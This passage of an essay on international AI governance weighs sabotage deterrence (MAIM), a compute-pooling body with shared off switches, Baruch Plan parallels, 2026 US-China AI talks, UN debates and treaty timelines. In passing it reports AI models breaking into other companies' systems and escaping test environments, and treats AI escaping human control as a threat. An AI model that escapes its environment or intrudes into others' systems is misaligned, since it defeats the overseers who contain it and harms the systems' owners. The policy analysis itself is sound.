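Breakout time is shortest with several developers, because the leading states would already have companies working just below the limit. But the size of the lead a state would gain may matter more. A state that broke the agreement might get only a few months ahead, since its rivals would be equally ready. A state that seized the only frontier project would have a larger lead, because other countries would have closed their own projects.

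#### Sanctions and chip denial

Scher and colleagues would respond to a violation with diplomacy and economic sanctions before anything more forceful. Denying chips works best against countries that import them, and it works only before those countries have enough for one decisive training run. Sanctions also tend to work slowly. The sanctions Western countries imposed on Russia in 2022 damaged its economy but did not end its invasion of Ukraine.

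Sanctions would be weakest against the United States and China, since either could hurt the economies of states that tried to punish it. Switching off a violator's chips remotely would be a faster penalty, but it depends on secure devices that engineers have not yet built.

### Deterrence by sabotage

If sanctions are too slow, a state might attack the project instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) argues that the major powers may soon deter one another with this threat. It calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Each state would know that a rival could sabotage any project that seemed likely to give it dominance or to escape control, so none would start one.

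*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes sabotage that could begin with cyberattacks, escalate to corrupting a rival's models, and end with the destruction of data centres or chip factories. The threat of sabotage alone might make states restrain themselves. It might also arise by default, since it does not need a treaty.

Hendrycks and his co-authors say they are describing a likely situation and do not advocate attacks. They think careful management could prevent both escalation and dangerous projects. Data centres are easy to damage and hard to defend, which supports their view that the threat is real.

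The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in several ways, though. A missile launch is unmistakable, but no clear event separates an ordinary training run from an attempt to gain dominance. A government that relied on spies might attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one, particularly if the decisive advance was an algorithm. During an intelligence explosion, it might have only weeks to decide whether to attack.

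Sabotage may also fail to stop the project. A state can keep copies of its model weights elsewhere, and it would learn from repeated cyberattacks how to defend itself. It might move its chips underground, where inspectors would also have more trouble finding them. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret weapons programme.

A missile strike on an American or Chinese data centre could start a war between nuclear powers, so a rival may not believe a threat to launch one. Even if the threat worked, states with equally capable AI would still compete to automate their economies and armies faster.

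One large project would be easier to watch and to disable than many companies with data centres in several countries. If the United States and China both belonged to it, neither would have much reason to attack it, but a project run by a Western coalition that excluded China would be an obvious target.

#### Combining the threat with an international body

One proposal from 2026 would build this kind of deterrence into an international organisation. The organisation would hold most of the world's frontier computing power in a few secure facilities and coordinate AI development there, as MAGIC would. It could deny compute to members that broke the rules and to anyone who used the chips dangerously. Every member state could also monitor the facilities and help to shut them down, so members could stop the organisation if it tried to seize power. They could use shared off switches or, in an extreme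 case, attack the facilities.

The proposal answers two objections to plain MAIM. Governments would see what was happening in the facilities without relying on spies, and they could stop a project without bombing it. Monitoring would also cover how people use finished models, which limits on training do not. But hidden chips would be no easier to find, so a state that kept 10,000 back would have the same opportunity as under a halt.

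The off switches also create a risk of unnecessary stops. Suppose 20 governments could each stop all work alone, and each had a 5% chance a year of doing so by mistake or to extract a concession. The chance of at least one unnecessary stop would be about 64% a year. That may be tolerable if the work can restart within days, but hospitals and power companies that depended on the models would need a backup. Requiring several governments to agree would reduce unnecessary stops, but it would make it harder to stop a powerful member with loyal allies.

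Under the proposal, France, Britain, the European Union or other willing states would start the coalition. They would announce in advance which AI developments might lead them to intervene, to pressure the leading powers to join. But these states depend on the United States for much of their defence and many of their chips. Washington might reasonably doubt that they would sabotage an American data centre, in which case the announcement would put little pressure on it.

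## Could governments agree to either, and in time?

Governments have faced a similar choice before. In 1946 the United States proposed that one international body should own the world's dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union refused. Over the next 25 years governments built a looser system, in which countries kept their own nuclear programmes and inspectors checked many of them. MAGIC resembles the 1946 plan, while Belfield's inspectorate and chip agreement copy the later system.

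### The plan for an international atomic authority

Early in 1946 Dean Acheson, the American under secretary of state, asked a small group of consultants to work out how to control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, chaired the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer shaped much of its thinking. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, which the government released that March, divided nuclear work into dangerous and safe activities. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control uranium mining worldwide and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries could do safe work, such as medical research, under licence.

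The consultants thought inspecting national plants would fail. A country could run an enrichment plant peacefully until it decided to make a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess its intentions. If the Authority alone could own such plants, anyone else's would be a violation whatever its purpose. A rule allowing only one AI developer would be easier to police for the same reason.

They also worried that good physicists would not want to spend their careers inspecting other people's work, and that an agency that did no research would soon miss new ways of cheating. This is one of the better arguments for a joint AI laboratory, since inspectors who had never trained a frontier model might not recognise a new way of evading the limit. An inspectorate could partly solve this by hiring researchers from the companies.

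The consultants were too optimistic about "denaturing" nuclear fuel, which meant mixing in other isotopes so that nobody could easily make a bomb from it. This works for uranium but not reliably for plutonium, so some of the work they called safe was more dangerous than they thought. A compute threshold could fail in the same way by permitting training runs that later prove dangerous.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented an amended plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added penalties for violators and insisted that no member of the Security Council could veto them. The United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working.

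### Why the Soviet Union refused

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and would discuss controls separately. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and factories to foreigners and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Even after destroying those bombs, the Americans would have known how to build more.

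Soviet officials also expected the United States and its allies to have a majority in the Authority, which would have controlled part of the Soviet energy supply. Without the veto, the Soviet Union could not have stopped that majority from punishing it. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, as summarised in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an unfair attempt to preserve American dominance.

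A fairer offer might have failed too. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and his spies already had details of the American design. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, has argued that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb in any case. Historians disagree about how sincere the American offer was. In December 1946 the UN's atomic commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

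MacAskill's coalition has a similar problem with the order of its steps. China would have to stop frontier training while the United States and its allies trained the largest models yet, and most of the promised benefits would come later. Chinese officials might reasonably ask what would make the coalition keep its promises once it had superintelligence.

### What the looser system delivered

The IAEA, founded in 1957, left nuclear plants under national ownership. It helped countries use nuclear energy and inspected some of what they built. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which took effect in 1970, most countries promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. The five countries that had already tested bombs could keep them, but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. France and China did not join until 1992.

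President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably deserves some of the credit, along with American security guarantees that made it safer for allies to go without a bomb. But the arms race between the superpowers continued. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, and by 1986 the world had around 70,000 nuclear warheads.

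Boudreaux and colleagues think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. The treaty also required little of them at first. The United States and China might find a similar bargain on AI attractive, because they could forbid everyone else from training frontier models while they kept competing. That would reduce the number of possible accidents and thefts, but the most important race, the one between the two countries, would continue. Like Belfield's chip agreement, the bargain might also cause resentment among the countries left out. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* notes this danger in any club of advanced states.

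*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear system and the Chemical Weapons Convention as the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI. The chemical treaty is closer to a halt because it bans the weapons for every member, including the great powers. Negotiations in Geneva took more than a decade, and the United States did not finish destroying its stockpile until 2023, long after it had decided it could do without chemical weapons. Neither the American nor the Chinese government thinks it can do without advanced AI.

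A few allies have managed to share ownership of a sensitive project for 50 years. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany, now Germany, have jointly run Urenco, a company that enriches uranium, since the early 1970s. But one employee of a Dutch subcontractor, A. Q. Khan, was able to give away Urenco's most valuable secret. He took its centrifuge designs to Pakistan in the 1970s, and Pakistan used them in its bomb programme.

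### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Experts still disagree about whether advanced AI could escape control, whereas nobody doubted after Hiroshima that atomic bombs worked. Governments would therefore have to give up something valuable to prevent a danger that many officials doubt. The American government also owned its entire nuclear programme in 1946, but private companies own most frontier AI today, and their customers and investors would resist shutting it down.

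The situation is more favourable than in 1946 in one way. The United States then had a monopoly on the atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union, which had none, feared being frozen in second place. China is only six or seven months behind the United States in AI, by the estimates given earlier, so Washington would give up a smaller advantage by stopping, and Beijing would accept a smaller disadvantage.

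Boudreaux and colleagues think an AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of "AI stability" and see the benefit of mutual restraint. Both Cold War superpowers eventually accepted that a nuclear war would destroy them, but a government that expects to control superintelligence may think it can win.

The biggest difference between nuclear weapons and AI may be the consequences of failing to agree. Humanity survived the collapse of the Baruch Plan because the countries that built bombs controlled them and feared retaliation. The threat of retaliation would not deter an AI system that had escaped control, so governments might not have a quarter of a century to build a second-best arrangement.

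### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The American and Chinese governments are now talking about AI, but they have agreed to very little. At their Beijing summit in May, Trump and Xi Jinping decided to hold a new round of AI safety talks. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials thought the talks could give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Such talks can be useful even if nobody expects a treaty.

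#### The September dialogue

After Xi's state visit in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The two governments also agreed on a communication channel for incidents. At talks before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed alerts for incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

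The White House did not define "incident", and Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. If an American model broke into a Chinese power company's network, a quick call could stop Beijing from mistaking the accident for an attack by the American government. But if the model only escaped its test environment and harmed nobody, American officials might decide they had nothing to report.

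Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, welcomed the dialogue but said it must not "drift toward global governance". The September agreement set no limit on training and gave neither side a right to inspect anything.

#### Shenzhen

In a speech before Trump's trip to China in November, Bessent said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences. Mint reported that he wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up the direct channel for serious incidents. The leaders had already announced that channel in September, so officials apparently still had work to do on it.

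Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. His clearest statement, in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

Neither government put this in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA. In the Chinese account, Xi said the countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. The article also raised the question of what would count as human involvement. An army could claim to have kept the promise whether a commander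 approved a whole operation once or had to confirm every strike.

Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI, but neither side has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026). It goes further than the promise that Joe Biden and Xi made in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding could reduce the risk of a faulty system starting a war if the armed forces followed it, but it has almost no bearing on who may train frontier models.

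On 20 November Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details or dates. The statement was still a notable change for Trump, who had called fears of AI taking over a "hoax" in September.

The two countries continued to compete throughout. On 16 November the American government restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the restriction, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the military understanding would not affect the contest for AI supremacy, and called the American companies' lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

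### The two governments' objections

Trump objects above all to international control. In Shenzhen he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. VOA reported that he also called it "almost completely good", while saying that people had to watch its bad elements. He might accept an agreement with Xi but not a UN agency, so his position leaves more room for a deal between the two leaders than for MAGIC.

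China's government speaks more favourably of international rules but has not endorsed slowing AI development. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun's response in September to questions about the American executives' calls for a slowdown. He said that "fear-mongering" and confrontation would only disrupt global governance, and called for open and inclusive development.

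A Global Times editorial went further and accused Dario Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI and keep China out of global governance. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reported that Chinese AI executives had generally not called for a slowdown. But China's internet regulator has updated its safety framework to warn that AI might develop beyond human control. The authorities therefore seem to take the risk seriously but distrust the proposed remedy, especially when it comes from an American company that also wants tighter limits on China's access to technology.

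Washington's fear of falling behind may be just as hard to ease. Amodei says democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how large that lead would have to be, and reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer. She argues that Americans judge China's progress partly by things that matter little to frontier AI, so good news about the gap in model capabilities does not reassure them.

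If she is right, American leaders would never think a coalition project's lead was long enough to let them slow down for safety, which is the purpose of the lead in MacAskill's plan. A larger budget would not solve this problem. Limiting both countries at the same time would avoid the question of how much lead is enough, but both would have to trust the inspections.

### The September debates at the UN

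Other governments are more willing to support international rules. Twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, adopted a declaration on 21 September that AI must remain under human control. The next day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. He welcomed the speeches but wanted every country to license AI companies and halt the most dangerous work.

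Trump told the same assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported that he also said the United States was far ahead of China and would stay there.

On 23 September the Security Council heard from Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and others. The French foreign minister called for an international framework, and Britain promised to make AI central to its 2027 G20 presidency. China's ambassador wanted stronger regulation and emergency response mechanisms. Kratsios opposed a global regulator and wanted each government to build its own institutions (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026).

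Amodei suggested starting with "narrow" agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). Nearly every state has renounced biological weapons, so this ban would require few new concessions. It would help prevent misuse but do little about loss of control. Amodei also called for common tests for loss of control, which would be closer to a safety-standards agreement.

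Altman told the council that no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone else. That principle is in tension with any monopoly, though supporters of a joint project could reply that many countries would own it. Neither he nor Amodei proposed merging their companies.

### What each option would ask for

| Option | Washington | Beijing | Other states | Companies |
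|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single developer for the world | Give up its lead and control of frontier work | Close its frontier programmes and rely on a shared laboratory | Enforce the ban with little access to the research | Stop frontier training |
| Coalition project | Share chips, weights and some decisions with allies | Stop frontier training in return for a small stake | Founders pay and vote; others accept the limit | Work for the project or stay below the limit |
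| Several developers under compute limits | Admit inspectors and restrain its own companies | The same | Report chips and deny them to violators | Apply for licences and open data centres to inspection |
| Shared safety standards | Require tests and incident reports | The same | Adopt compatible rules | Pay for the tests and disclose failures |
| Halt treaty | Give up its lead and restrict research | Stop while behind, in return for an equal veto | Follow limits that two powers set | Abandon the race to build better general models |

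Shared standards are closest to what the US and Chinese governments already accept. Bessent wants to exchange testing methods, and China wants cooperation on safety. Both could adopt the same tests without giving an international agency power over their companies.

Compute limits would be much harder to agree on, because foreign inspectors would have to enter data centres that each government considers vital to its security. Both countries would at least face the same demands, which matters to Beijing, and a bilateral agreement need not create the global regulator that Trump rejects.

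The United States and eight allies could start the coalition project without Beijing's consent, which gives it one political advantage over all the agreements with China. But Trump said on 20 November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, which conflicts with MacAskill's plan to put half the project's computing power in other founding countries. If all the chips stayed in the United States, the allies would lose the strongest protection the plan gives them.

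Allies may also be reluctant to help exclude China, since Asian and European governments trade heavily with both China and the United States. According to Asia Times (2026), 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, formed AI partnerships with China at a conference in Shanghai in July. They might prefer those partnerships to a small free stake in an American-led project.

The halt treaty's form suits Trump's diplomacy better than its content does. MIRI's draft needs only two governments to start, and neither would answer to the UN. But both would have to stop work that they see as a source of national power. The world developer suits Trump's diplomacy least, because it combines the halt treaty's demands with the international authority he opposes.

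### How long an agreement might take

The table shows estimates of when an AI agreement would take effect if governments started in January 2027 and moved as fast as they did in earlier cases. Those cases are only roughly comparable, and there is no successful precedent for a single world developer.

| Precedent | Time from the first push to taking effect | Nearest AI equivalent | In effect by |
|---|---|---|---|
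| Washington-Moscow hotline | 10 months after the Cuban missile crisis | Incident channel | Late 2027 |
| Intelsat | 2 years | Coalition project | Early 2029 |
| IAEA | 3½ years from Eisenhower's speech | International inspectorate | Mid-2030 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 8 years from the first UN resolution | Compute agreement | 2035 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 17 years from the start of formal work | Halt treaty | 2044 |

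Forecasts of AGI range from the next few years to the middle of the century. If it arrived in 2029, a hotline would be ready and a coalition might just have signed its first agreements. By 2035, governments would have had time to set up an inspectorate and perhaps reach a compute agreement. By around 2050, any of these would be a reasonable hope. Kinniment and colleagues measured rapid progress, so it would be unwise to plan only for the late dates.

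These figures may be too pessimistic, because most of those treaties needed agreement among dozens of states, and two governments can move faster. The United States and Russia negotiated New START, which limited their nuclear weapons, in about a year and brought it into force in early 2011. They could move that quickly because they had decades of experience counting and inspecting missiles. For AI, inspectors would have to develop many of their methods first, and engineers may need years to make secure devices for chips.

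American law adds another delay. A formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. A president can make some agreements without that support, but the next president can abandon them more easily than a treaty. If a new administration took office in January 2029 and worked as fast as Intelsat's founders, it would have its first agreement in 2031.

Compute limits would also go out of date during the talks. With algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP set at the start of four years of talks would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10^22 by the end to have the same effect. Negotiators would do better to decide early who may change the limit and how, and to set the number last.

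### Whether a shock would make a joint project possible

MacAskill wants designs ready in case a shock makes governments willing to act. Past shocks have produced agreements quickly, but mostly modest ones. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and a convention requiring states to notify one another of nuclear accidents was in force by October. The broader Convention on Nuclear Safety took another ten years, and even that relies on countries reviewing one another's reports rather than compulsory inspections.

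Hiroshima led the American government to offer international ownership of dangerous nuclear facilities within a year. This is the best evidence that leaders will consider a radical plan after a shock. It also suggests that considering one is not enough, because Stalin reacted to Hiroshima by wanting a bomb, while American officials came to fear an arms race.

The events of 2026 fit the more modest pattern. Models broke into other companies' systems in the summer, and governments responded in September with the incident channel and a voluntary accord with the companies. Trump's "joint guardrails" came after growing technology outages had put him under political pressure and he had replaced his cyber director. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, speaking to VOA about military AI, expects deadly mistakes to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

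How governments react to an alarming AI event would depend heavily on whom they blame. An accident in an American laboratory might persuade both governments that the technology itself is dangerous. A Chinese breakthrough, or an attack that Americans traced to a Chinese model, would more likely lead to larger budgets and tighter export controls. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 led to larger budgets for American missile and space programmes. Qian says many people in Washington still feel the shock of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model surprised them in early 2025.

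The shock would also have to come early enough. Suppose AGI is five years away and each year brings a 20% chance of an accident that is serious enough to change minds but leaves governments able to respond. If an agreement takes two years to negotiate, the accident has to happen in the first three years, which has about a 49% chance. If officials have a draft ready and need only one year, the chance rises to 59%. If they need three and a half years, as the IAEA's founders did, it falls to 28%.

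The numbers are invented, but they support MacAskill's advice to prepare designs now, and they support it equally for every other option. A government in a panic would probably choose whatever had already been proposed and would take effect fastest. At present that is more likely to be emergency limits on the companies or a national takeover than a laboratory that nine countries have to staff and fund. The coalition would become a realistic choice only if American officials had already discussed it with their allies.

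### Whether small agreements lead to larger ones

An incident channel could be a useful first step towards a stronger agreement. Officials would have to agree on what counts as an incident, and they could later use the same definition to decide when a developer must stop. Scher and colleagues include secure communication in the second stage of their path to a halt treaty.

Rivals can also cooperate on safety technology while competing. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* discusses Jeffrey Ding's study of when the United States shared nuclear safety methods with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and when it failed to. One such technology was the permissive action link, a coded lock that stops anyone from arming a weapon without authorisation. Sharing a good lock can make both countries safer, but engineers who explain how it works may reveal something about their own weapons.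 Sharing tests for dangerous AI abilities poses a similar risk, because a rival may learn from a test which abilities to look for.

Military contacts between the United States and China suggest that a channel can also last for decades without achieving much. In 1998 the two countries signed a maritime agreement to reduce dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. China cancelled meetings under it in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The talks have resumed, and officials met in Shanghai this November, but a new memorandum on preventing accidents was making slow progress amid disagreements within the American administration, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). An AI channel that either side could close in the same way might be unavailable during a dispute over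 Taiwan, when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

Inspections would be better preparation for a joint project than a hotline, because MAGIC could use the same chip registry and inspectors as a compute agreement. If governments later decided that even licensed training was too dangerous, they could withdraw the licences and, if they wished, let one shared laboratory continue.

But successful inspections would also weaken the case for that laboratory. If inspectors could show that several developers were obeying strict limits, governments would have less reason to take on the political difficulty of creating a monopoly. If they could not, nobody could trust the ban meant to protect the monopoly either. An international owner never replaced the nuclear inspectors, and after 1957 no major power seriously tried to revive the Baruch Plan.

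The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. They could take a small step there by agreeing on what counts as an AI incident and setting a deadline for reporting one. Letting each other visit a data centre would be a much larger step, since neither government has yet offered the other any access to the sites where its companies train AI.
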